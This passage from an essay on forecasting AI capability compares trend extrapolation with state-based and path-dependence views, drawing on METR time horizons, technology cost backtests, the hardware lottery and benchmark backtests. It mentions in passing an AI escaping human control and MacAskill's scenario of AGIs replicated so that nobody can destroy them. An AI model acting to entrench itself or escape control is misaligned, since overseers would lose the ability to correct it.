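The trend forecaster averages the last n yearly changes and adds k times that average to y. This removes the m²k², but the average is itself a little wrong. An average of n changes has a variance of s²/n, and multiplying it by k multiplies the variance by k²:

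trend forecast: s²k + s²k²/n

Both errors contain s²k, which is the luck still to come, and no amount of history reduces it. The remaining terms are m²k² and s²k²/n. The k² cancels when you compare them, so the trend forecast has the smaller expected squared error whenever

|m| > s/√n

The right-hand side is the standard error of the estimated drift. Extrapolation therefore improves the forecast if the true drift is larger than the typical error in estimating it, whether the forecast is for next year or ten years ahead.

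If a score has a drift of 10 points a year and noise of 15, the drift estimated from four past changes has a standard error of 7.5. That is smaller than the drift, so the trend forecast has a lower expected RMSE than the no-change forecast, at 16.8 against 18.0 one year ahead and 50 against 60 five years ahead. With only one past change, the standard error is 15, and the no-change forecast would be more accurate.

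Squaring both sides gives the length of record needed, n > (s/m)². This length varies widely among real technologies, as Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and noise show.

| Technology | Drift in log cost per year | Noise | Past yearly changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | about 16 |
| Crude oil | 0.01 | 0.07 | about 50 |

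A drift of −0.50 means the cost falls 39% a year, and −0.02 means it falls 2%. The last two record lengths are rough because the published drifts are rounded. Two years of transistor prices, which give one annual change, were enough to make extrapolation worthwhile, but 20 years of oil prices were not.

Technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line puts the noise at 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. At a rate of 0.50, the noise is 0.40, which is still smaller than the rate, so one past change is enough to beat a forecast of no change. If AI capability behaves like a fast-improving technology, a short record should be enough to beat that forecast too. But that is a weak test, and the open question about AI is which rate to use.

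METR's interval of 166 to 240 days comes from repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and runs, so it measures how much the slope depends on the tasks METR happened to use. It doesn't measure how different the slope could have been if research had gone better or worse, so it is not the standard error in this formula. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the software business, resamples the models instead of the tasks. That comes closer to s/√n, although a dozen or so models from a few developers are hardly independent.

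### Tests on other technologies

The formula assumes constant drift. To test whether real technologies come close enough to that, Farmer and Lafond backtested it on cost records. They started with 66 technologies, including hard drives, polyester fibre and Japanese beer, and dropped 13 that had no statistically significant improvement. For each of the other 53, they started from every possible past year, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

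The errors grew with distance roughly as k + k²/n, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent noise would produce. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to runs of good and bad years, in which unusually fast progress one year tends to continue into the next. These runs make five recent changes less informative than five independent ones would be. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for the runs, using one correlation value for all technologies, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at almost every distance, but they had chosen that value to produce the match.

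Forecast errors became smaller as the length of record increased from four years to 16. If drifts changed often, adding older data would have made the errors larger. The data contain several clear structural breaks, but they were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

This is good evidence for extrapolation, with some weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that were not improving, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. They identified these from the full records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast. All the series are costs per unit, so applying the result to AI capability means assuming that scores behave like prices.

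In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Moore's law, in the general form they used, is a pure time trend in which costs fall exponentially. Wright's law ties costs to a cause, cumulative production, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. Goddard's law uses annual production instead, to represent economies of scale. The other three were combinations or variants of these.

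Nagy and colleagues backtested each law from every possible starting year. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error, which they used to score the forecasts, typically grew by 2.5% a year for both laws. The errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. So the choice of law for AI matters less than whether AI follows any law closely.

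Wright's and Moore's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. For example, if cumulative production grows by 20% a year while costs fall by 10%, production doubles every 3.8 years and costs fall by a third in that time. "10% cheaper every year" and "a third cheaper with every doubling of production" then describe the same history. The two laws give different forecasts only if production's growth rate changes. Wright's law should then do better if learning is what lowers costs.

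In AI, too, a rule based on training computation and a trend line over time can give similar forecasts. As long as computation grows steadily, we can't use past scores to tell them apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the forecast errors of Wright's law and Moore's law had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

Wright's law has a small lead, but it gives the cost at a certain level of production, so anyone who wants the cost on a certain date has to forecast production first. A trend against time doesn't require that step. Nagy and colleagues also tried a law by the economist William Nordhaus that combines time and cumulative production. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the comparison.

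### How much history to use

If the drift never changed, forecasters should always use the whole record. Forecasters of AI have several records to choose from, and their forecasts depend heavily on the choice. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes. Anthropic released that model on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. The table extrapolates from 60 minutes over those 346 days using three doubling times, each from a different stretch of METR's data.

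| Models behind the rate | Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | When METR published the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.2 hours | March 2025, as "approximately every seven months" |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 6.2 hours | 29 January 2026 |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 14.8 hours | 29 January 2026 |

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary. A doubling time of 97 days would have predicted this exactly. The forecast based on the shortest record was the closest, at about a quarter too high, while the one based on the longest record was almost four times too low, the largest error.

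But nobody could have made the two better forecasts in February 2025. METR published the 131-day and 89-day rates only a week before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and it estimated them partly from models released after February 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the speed-up came from METR's new set of tasks, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Even the seven-month rate was published a few weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, gave that model a horizon of about 50 minutes. Extrapolating from 50 minutes with a seven-month doubling time gives a forecast of about 2.6 hours.

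The first version mentioned that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR's original report suggested a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. Starting from 60 minutes, this range gives about 5 to 14 hours, which includes the right answer. Anyone who used the faster rate in March 2025 would have done well, but so few points were weak evidence for abandoning a trend based on six years of data.

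Using a longer record reduces the effect of noise but can add bias if the rate has changed. Suppose that, apart from noise, a score rose by 10 points a year for four years and has risen by 20 a year for the last two, and that the new pace will last. The six-year average will be about 13.3 points a year, which is 6.7 too low. The average of the last two years has no such bias, but noise affects it more. If the yearly noise is 5 points, the expected squared error in the rate is 49 for the full record (roughly 44 from bias and 4 from noise) and 12.5 for the short one. If the noise is 15 points, the errors are 82 and 112.5, and the forecaster should use all six years despite the change in pace. The two records are equally accurate when the noise is about 11.5 points.

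Long records mostly gave better forecasts for Farmer and Lafond's technologies, but a short record did better on METR's measurements over this one year. A single year is little evidence that short records are better for AI in general, but it makes the long-run rate look like a poor default. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by someone who works at METR, describes a similar experience. In early 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the rate since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month after making forecasts for software engineering, the writer already found them much too conservative.

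For the next milestone, the choice of historical record still changes the forecast date by more than a year. Starting from 12 hours on 5 February 2026, a horizon of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away. It arrives in April 2028 at 207 days per doubling, in June 2027 at 131 days and in January 2027 at 89 days. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits one line to the data since 2019 and another to the data since 2023. Publishing both lines is more honest than picking the one that did best last year, because the spread between them is often larger than the error band around either.

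### Why a trend should continue

A trend line doesn't show what caused the trend, so a sceptic can reasonably ask why it should continue next year. Inflation-adjusted coal prices have stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend, while the cost of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The sceptic could ask why solar shouldn't become more expensive and coal cheaper over the next 20 years.

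In Farmer and Lafond's backtests, trends persisted often enough for extrapolation to work without an explanation for each one. Using 33 years of solar prices, and error sizes checked against the other technologies, they estimated a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. A probability like this is a better answer than "trends continue" or "trends break" because it accounts for the breaks that other technologies went through.

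Some AI trends also have known causes. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that some inputs to forecasts have predictive value. Growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware, investment reflects the bets of people risking their own money, and scaling laws have been regular so far. They add that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes, so nobody can say how well calibrated its methods are.

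The sceptic's point is stronger for long-range forecasts. The trend forecast's squared error is s²k + s²k²/n. When k equals n, the two terms are equal, so a forecast that reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back has twice the squared error it would have if the drift were known. METR's record covers about six years, so a forecast from it reaches that point in the early 2030s, and one based on models since 2024 reaches it much sooner. The formula also assumes that the drift stays constant. Ho and colleagues similarly caution that their own extrapolation ignores what drives the trend and so can't predict a slowdown.

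Even critics of long-range extrapolation accept it over short periods. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a line that has been steady for many years can often be extended by another year or two. It objects to what people infer from the line.

### What a height on the chart means

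Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has fallen along a fairly straight line. Someone could extend the line and correctly forecast perplexity for 2027. But nobody could have worked out in advance which level of perplexity goes with which standard of chess, and nobody knows at which level an AI becomes able to kill everyone. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* concludes that the only way to find out is to run the AI.

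METR's time horizon partly answers this, because most people have some idea of what an eight-hour software task involves, while almost nobody can interpret a capability score of 2.65. But the hours need careful reading, because METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and the people it times have little background on them. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI's success matched what one would expect from the contractors' times. At that ratio, a job that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

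Increasing the horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian estimate from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They find that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling in 2023 may thus represent quite a different amount of progress from a doubling in 2026.

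Trend forecasters can reply that the rate of improvement may carry over to real work even where the measured level of performance doesn't. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. AIs did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy ones. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ. If the horizon for one kind of work stays 5 to 18 times shorter than for another, and both double every 207 days, the first kind runs between 1.3 and 2.4 years behind the second. Not knowing the ratio then leaves the length of the delay uncertain but limited, so people can still plan around it.

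This reply applies only to work similar enough to METR's tasks to have a time horizon. It doesn't help with events such as a company replacing its programmers or an AI escaping human control, because there is no agreed horizon at which they would happen. *The Customer Is the Builder* does not try to date such events from the trend. It calls its dates an extrapolation of the fitted trend and warns that even a successful check against later models cannot show when customers will leave software vendors. State-based forecasters have the same difficulty, since a list of chips and staff doesn't show the score at which a company will cut jobs.

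## The case that the order of events matters

During the Second World War, the US government controlled wages but let employers offer better benefits, and many began to provide health insurance. Workers came to expect it, and insurers built their businesses around selling to companies. The wage controls ended long ago, but employers still provide the insurance. *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) takes this history from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. Hacker's account starts with Franklin Roosevelt, who pushed through public pensions but not national health care. Page suspects that American politics would look different if Roosevelt had pursued health care first.

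On this view, early and partly accidental events close off options, and someone who looks only at today's chips, laws and test scores can miss which ones. A growth rate doesn't help much either, because it measures the speed of progress but not its direction.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, accepts that studying only the present is often enough. He repeats an example from the sociologist George Homans about a navy assessing how vulnerable a ship is to magnetic mines. The ship's magnetic charge built up through countless small events, but the navy can measure the charge and ignore the events. Pierson argues that when a process reinforces itself, however, someone who studies only the present will miss both the event that set its direction and the mechanism that sustains it. A forecaster especially needs to know the mechanism, because the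 direction will probably last until something disrupts it.

### How early choices become hard to reverse

The best-known examples come from the economists Paul David, who wrote about the QWERTY keyboard, and Brian Arthur. Their mechanism is increasing returns, in which an option becomes more attractive relative to the alternatives as more people choose it. Pierson lists four causes that Arthur identified. If an option is expensive to set up, further use spreads the setup cost over more uses. People get better at using it with practice. It may work better when others use it too, as QWERTY typewriters did once most typists had learned that layout. And people who want to back the winner choose what they expect others to choose, which can make the expectation come true.

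Past investment has a similar effect. Suppose a company can spend $30 million on software for chip A, which earns it $10 million a year, or the same amount on software for chip B, which earns $12 million. Starting from nothing, it should pick B. But if it has already built the software for A, switching costs another $30 million and brings in only $2 million more each year, so it takes 15 years to pay off. People often call this a sunk cost. Pierson dislikes the term because economists use it for past spending that should have no bearing on current decisions. The money spent on A is gone either way, but the company stays with A because it has working software for A and none for B.

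Institutions can support each other in the same way. The economist Douglass North used this to explain why poor countries don't simply copy the rules of rich ones and catch up. Organisations adapt to the rules they operate under, and new institutions then form around those organisations. North observed that if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Pierson thinks politics is even more prone to this than markets, partly because a politician facing re-election suffers the drawbacks of a change now, while somebody else enjoys the benefits later.

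The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with an avoidable mistake. They argue that investors can fund a better technology through years of losses until it pays off, and that patents let them keep the gains. Pierson replies that much of the gain from a cluster of firms such as Silicon Valley goes to people other than the investors, and that nobody can patent a legal system.

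Pierson also calls sequence crucial in the Pólya urn, even though the order of past draws doesn't help to predict later ones. He means that early draws have more influence than late ones. If you add an extra maroon ball to an urn with one ball of each colour, the expected long-run share of maroon rises from 50% to 67%. If you wait until the urn holds 50 of each, it rises only to 50.5%, so someone who wants to change the outcome will have more effect by acting early.

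### Page's objection to increasing returns

Page uses urn models to argue that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to affect the long run. In these models, increasing returns means that drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw.

To show that they aren't necessary, he starts with one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown work the same way. Every draw makes the drawn colour less likely, because it adds a ball of a different colour. The first time red is drawn, for example, its share falls from one in four to one in five. But if you count red and maroon as one colour and green and brown as another, you have the ordinary Pólya urn, whose shares can settle at any level. Red and maroon can therefore come to dominate together although neither reinforces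 itself, and the same could happen with chips and the software written for them.

Page uses another urn to show that increasing returns aren't sufficient for path dependence. It starts with one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, which raises the chance of maroon from 1/3 to 2/5. Drawing brown adds only brown balls, in batches that grow over time. Both colours have increasing returns, yet the urn always ends up almost entirely brown. Page thinks the same thing happened with cars. Petrol, steam and electric cars all got cheaper with scale, but he expects petrol would win in a million reruns of history because its advantage was so large. That can't be tested, so it rests on a judgement about engineering.

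*Revised-Path Dependence* (Bednar, Page and Toole, 2012) reaches a similar result for a class of models in which later events can change earlier ones. If the random draws favour one outcome, the long run is the same whatever happened at the start.

Page's own explanation is constraints, meaning that one choice gets in the way of another. He first considers choices that only help each other. Suppose that three projects each lose 5 on their own, but every pair creates an extra 6. Together they are worth 18 − 15, or 3. A planner who can return to rejected proposals will build all three after seeing the last one, whatever the order.

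Suppose two projects are worth 5 and 7 on their own but compete for the same site, so building both reduces their combined value by 10. If the project worth 5 is proposed first, the planner builds it and then rejects the other, which would add 7 − 10, or −3. If the project worth 7 is proposed first, the planner builds it and rejects the one worth 5. When construction is irreversible and nobody knows what will be proposed next, the order of proposals determines which project gets built.

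However, anyone who can see which project stands on the site doesn't need to know the order. Page points out that, in general, only the set of past choices matters unless their effects on each other grow or fade over time, for example as people build up habits and skills around a choice. Much of what people call lock-in is therefore visible in the present, and a careful enough state-based forecaster can include it.

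### The hardware lottery

In AI, one well-known version of the argument is about chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's connections. But training a network takes huge numbers of matrix multiplications, and ordinary processors were slow at these because they carried out instructions one at a time. Graphics chips, developed for games and films, could do many of the multiplications at once, and researchers began to train networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google paper described using 16,000 processor cores to classify cats. A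 year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Software also put neural networks at a disadvantage. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited systems built from logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. A forecaster in 1990 who looked at the leading AI systems, or at their recent progress, would have had little reason to expect neural networks to succeed. Knowing why neural networks were failing would have helped more. Some researchers had argued since the early 1980s that the networks needed massively parallel hardware, so a forecaster could have watched for a cheap source of it.

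But neural networks did eventually succeed. Unsuitable hardware delayed them by decades, which shows only that history affected the timing. Evidence that it affects the final result would be good ideas that never get suitable chips. Hooker's candidate is capsule networks, a design meant to help image-recognition systems handle rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, an alternative to the transformer, the network design that chips are increasingly built for.

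The economics of chips make this plausible. Hooker wrote that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. A chip is only viable if it stays in use for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore prefer established ideas. Investors did fund hardware start-ups, as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict, but the ones Hooker describes aimed to make neural networks even faster.

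*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a market. Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, may have failed because they didn't suit the available hardware or because they aren't very good.

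### Government money and AI patents

Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021), in *The direction of technical change in AI*, looked for the influence of early events in 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019. They counted how many chains of citations pass through each patent on the way from the oldest work to the newest. A patent with three chains leading in and four leading out scores 3 × 4, or 12. This method identifies patents that few others cite directly but that a lot of later work builds on. Two patents on statistical speech recognition from the 1980s, one from Bell Labs and one from IBM, each received fewer than 200 citations in 30 years, although statistical speech recognition laid the foundations for today's voice assistants.

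Patents with government funding scored 224% higher on average than other patents, after adjustments for field, position in the network and several other features. In the version of the model that lets this effect change over time, a funded patent at the start of a chain scored about seven times as high as an unfunded one, and the difference disappeared about 31 steps later. Patents that government bodies filed themselves, mostly the armed forces and NASA, had an even larger advantage.

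This fits the idea that early events set the direction, but the government may have backed fields that were already about to take off. To address this, Iori and colleagues compared each funded patent with an unfunded one of similar field and timing, and the gap grew slightly. They also tried to isolate the effect of funding by using changes in military research, which presumably follow geopolitics more than the prospects of AI. The resulting estimate is far too large to believe, because it implies that funding multiplies a patent's score by more than 10¹⁷ when the whole network has only about 3 × 10¹⁹ chains. On ordinary citation counts, government-backed patents generally did worse than others.

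Even the matched comparison shows only that later work ran through the funded patents. If the Navy hadn't paid for an invention, a company might have made it two years later, and the chains would run through the company's patent instead.

### Whether the same technology would arrive anyway

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automation, argue that humanity will invent roughly the same things in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They think people can speed up the full automation of the economy but can't prevent it.

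The founders cite simultaneous invention as part of their evidence. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. They also point to isolated civilisations. After 10,000 years of separation, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had intensive agriculture, bureaucratic states and monumental buildings.

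The case of Hall and Héroult is good evidence that no single inventor was essential, but much weaker evidence that history doesn't matter, because both could draw on the same published science and so shared most of their technological past. Comparing the Aztecs and the Spanish is a better test, and the result is mixed. Critics of the argument reply that Spain, unlike the Aztecs, had an ocean-going empire.

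The critics add that one invention can have very different effects in different places. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters, while European printers needed only a few dozen letters. The critics also cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a computer warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. If he had passed it on, a nuclear war might have followed. His case is a strong reason to doubt that the future is fixed, but neither it nor the history of printing is evidence that inventions would have come in a different order.

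The two sides may disagree less than they seem to about forecasts that give dates. A pattern that holds roughly over 10,000 years allows for delays of centuries, whereas an AI forecaster wants to know whether something will happen in 2028 or 2038. Even if neural networks were certain to succeed eventually, unsuitable chips could still have delayed them by decades.

### Lock-in that could last indefinitely

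Even if the technology is bound to arrive, whoever controls it when it does could have a lasting influence. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarizes the paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the future may become much harder to change than the past was.

One of his mechanisms relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Whoever was in charge could write a constitution and train an AGI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it. They would then give the AGI the power to enforce it and store copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody could easily destroy them all. If later AGIs took over the work and their goals began to drift, the original could check them, so the constitution might last forever.

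MacAskill also expects many of the usual sources of change to disappear, such as the deaths of rulers, children's disagreements with their parents, and new technology that upsets established powers. Digital minds wouldn't age, their designers could choose their values, and a civilisation that had already invented everything important would face no more disruption from new inventions. If defenders could always hold a star system against attackers, the first division of space could also be permanent.

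In the terms of the Ergodic Theorem, the claim is that the world will enter states it can't leave. We can't test this against any historical record because the mechanisms don't exist yet. MacAskill isn't very confident that such events will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to make steering them very valuable. He gives a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid surge in AI capability, begins within ten years. A reader's comment under the summary makes the good objection that several immortal institutions with conflicting values might keep fighting, and natural selection among them would keep changing the outcome. Permanent defence would prevent this, but it is a strong assumption about technology nobody has built.

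### How to test for path dependence

You can test for path dependence by checking whether the order of earlier events improves predictions for new cases even with the present state held fixed. If it does, the Markov property fails. Page suggests a version of this test for statistical models, in which you predict an outcome from the set of past events and then see whether adding their order helps.

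Suppose 40 AI companies match on capability, computing power, staff and revenue. Half set up a safety team before their first successful product, and half set one up after it. Over the next two years, 12 of the 20 companies that set up the team first delay a release over a safety concern, compared with 6 of the other 20. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of 15, which is reasonable evidence that the order helps to predict delays. With only three companies in each group and the same underlying rates, the standard error would be 39 points and the comparison would be almost useless. Frontier AI looks more like the second case. Pierson describes the difficulty as having many variables and few cases, and sequences make it worse because each step is another variable.

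Even a clear result wouldn't prove that the order was the cause. Founders who worry about safety may both hire a safety team early and delay releases later, which would be an example of Heckman's spurious state dependence. The best evidence of a cause would come from cases where chance decided the order, for instance because a grant for the team arrived a year late.

Researchers can't make such a comparison for the world as a whole, because it never returns to an earlier state by a different route. They can get more cases by comparing companies, countries that adopted the same technologies in different orders, or technologies. Farmer and Lafond, for example, had data on dozens of technologies. But the cases in each comparison also differ in other ways that researchers have to account for.

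Experiments can test some parts of the argument directly. Engineers can run one algorithm on two kinds of chip, which is how they know that capsule networks perform poorly on specialized hardware. This shows that chips affect performance, but not that researchers abandoned a better idea as a result. Pierson also recommends checking the intermediate stages of a process. If software ties companies to a chip, the cost of switching should rise as their programmers write more of it.

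Long survival alone doesn't show that the order of events matters. Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who tracked American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for groups open to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades. Pierson takes this as strong evidence of positive feedback. But an association could also last because its cause stayed popular, in which case the cause's current popularity would be enough to forecast the association's future.

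### Forecasts that branch

If the order of events matters, a forecast is a tree of scenarios that branch at particular events, with a conditional probability for each branch.

Suppose a new AI design needs a different kind of chip. By 2029, manufacturers will be selling that chip and companies will have finished a large round of data-centre construction, with a 30% chance that the chip comes first. If it does, some of the new data centres will use it, and the design will have a 50% chance of overtaking today's designs by 2032. If the construction comes first, companies will already have filled the buildings with other chips, and the chance will be 10%. The overall probability is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%.

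In 2029, a forecaster whose snapshot records only that both events have happened will still say 22%, while someone who knows the order will say 50% or 10%, depending on which came first. But a snapshot that included the types of chip in the data centres would work as well as knowing the order, so the tree can also help a state-based forecaster decide what to count.

Trees are hard to score because only one branch happens, so nobody finds out whether the probabilities on the others were right. They also make it easy to explain any outcome afterwards. Once we know which technology won, we can nearly always find an early accident that favoured it, and we would have found a different accident if its rival had won. Writing down the branches and their probabilities in advance guards against this. It also helps us notice when a scenario is less likely than it sounds. A scenario with five steps,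 each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only a 33% chance of happening in full.

The other common mistake is to overrate lock-in. LISP and Prolog dominated AI research for decades but no longer do. Governments can sometimes make everyone switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, though he notes that the cost of switching was fairly low. In his account, change continues within limits until something weakens the mechanism that sustains the path, and then larger changes become possible.

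Lock-in is clearer when expressed as a yearly chance of ending. If 19 of Skocpol's 40 associations lasted 50 years above the 1% mark, the average loss was about 1.5% a year, and an association had an 86% chance of lasting another decade. At 10% a year, that chance would be 35%. Two forecasters could both call today's AI chips "locked in" while assuming rates this different.

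## How the two kinds of method score on the same data

State-based and trend forecasts both produce numbers, so a backtest can compare them on the same models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this with 38 open-weight language models released in 2023 and 2024, using six benchmarks that test instruction following, hard mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning.

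### Six routes from an input to a score

Each method starts from either a model's training computation or its release date. Computation is a fact about how a developer made the model, so the routes that start from it are state-based, while those that start from the date are trend forecasts. (Developers often train small models for longer than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore count the smallest amount of computation that should have produced an equally good model.)

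A forecaster can predict the benchmark score directly from either input, or first estimate the model's general capability and predict the score from that. One measure of general capability is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The other is the first principal component, or PC-1, a weighted sum of benchmark results that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It corresponds to the first of Ruan and colleagues' capability numbers. Each input can lead to the score directly, through Elo or through PC-1, which makes six routes.

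The routes through a capability measure need two equations:

capability = c × input + d

benchmark score = σ(e × capability + f)

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first equation only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored or, when the input was computation, those that no model trained with less computation had outscored. They fitted the second equation to all the models, assuming that capability relates to scores in the same way for frontier models as for the others. The direct routes use a single S-curve from the input to the score.

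For the backtest, they sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on.

### Predicting models that already exist

The first test covers only the last step, predicting a new model's benchmark score from some known fact about the model. PC-1 had the smallest RMSE, at 0.068 on a scale where 1 is full marks, so it typically missed by about 7 percentage points. The RMSE was 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for computation and 0.146 for release date.

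Present indicators scored clearly better in this test, but the test didn't forecast future AI. PC-1 (calculated here from the other five benchmarks) and Elo, like Ruan and colleagues' capability numbers, are available only once a model exists. The test therefore shows that a model's results on five benchmarks are a good guide to its result on the sixth.

Release date did badly partly because the test included small models as well as large ones. Qwen2.5-72B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B both came out in September 2024, and they scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge benchmark. A rule that uses only the date must predict about the same score for both, so its errors on the two will average at least about 19 points.

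*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a similar test on newer models. The method predicts a model's remaining benchmark scores from a few known ones, using only older models to learn how the benchmarks relate. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error was 12.0 points with one known score, 7.2 with five and 3.7 with ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month later, the median error fell from 12.4 points with one known score to 1.3 with ten.

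Newer models can also differ from older ones as a group. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which splits Epoch AI's models by release date at four cutoffs, removes this difference by measuring the new models against their own average. That is reasonable for comparing new models with each other, but a forecaster can't do it, because the average of next year's models is much of what they are trying to predict.

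### Predicting the next frontier models

In their second test, Pimpale and colleagues ran each route from start to finish and scored it only on frontier models. The errors for each route follow.

| Route | RMSE starting from computation | RMSE starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was the worst predictor in the first test, but the most accurate method in this one starts from it. The tests differ in two ways. This one leaves out small models, so predictions from the date are no longer thrown off by the gap in scores between small and large models released in the same month. The forecaster also isn't given the new model's PC-1 and has to predict it from the date or the computation.

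PC-1 was the best intermediate measure in both tests. The best route mixes the two kinds of method, since it uses a trend to forecast general capability and then a state-based rule to convert capability into a benchmark score. Among the direct routes, which don't use such a rule, forecasts from computation were slightly more accurate than forecasts from date.

The backtest also favored computation by using the actual training computation of each later model, which someone forecasting 2026 from early 2025 would have had to predict. Forecasts from computation still did worse on two of the three routes, probably because they miss improvements in algorithms, which a line fitted to dates captures.

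However, the second test uses very few models. In the published data, only four models set a new record on MMLU-Pro during the periods being predicted, and at most one did on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Records on different benchmarks also aren't independent. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B each set one on four of the six benchmarks, so an unusual result for either would affect most of the averages. The two columns of the table may also score different models, because the frontier depends on the input. The gap between 0.082 and 0.105 is therefore too small to support much of a conclusion.

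Pimpale and colleagues warn that their sample is small and that some test periods lasted only two months. They did not include a no-change forecast, which can do well over such short periods. On MMLU-Pro, the record went from 41% to 45%, 52%, 54% and 56%, so always predicting the previous record would have missed by 4, 7, 2 and 2 points, an RMSE of 4.3 points. That is about half the average error of the best route across all six benchmarks. The same forecast would have done much worse on the instruction-following benchmark, where Llama-3-70B raised the record from 60% to 81% in one step.

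### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for three benchmarks of AI agents. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. Cybench has 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, with scores scaled so that 1 matches an expert's reference solution.

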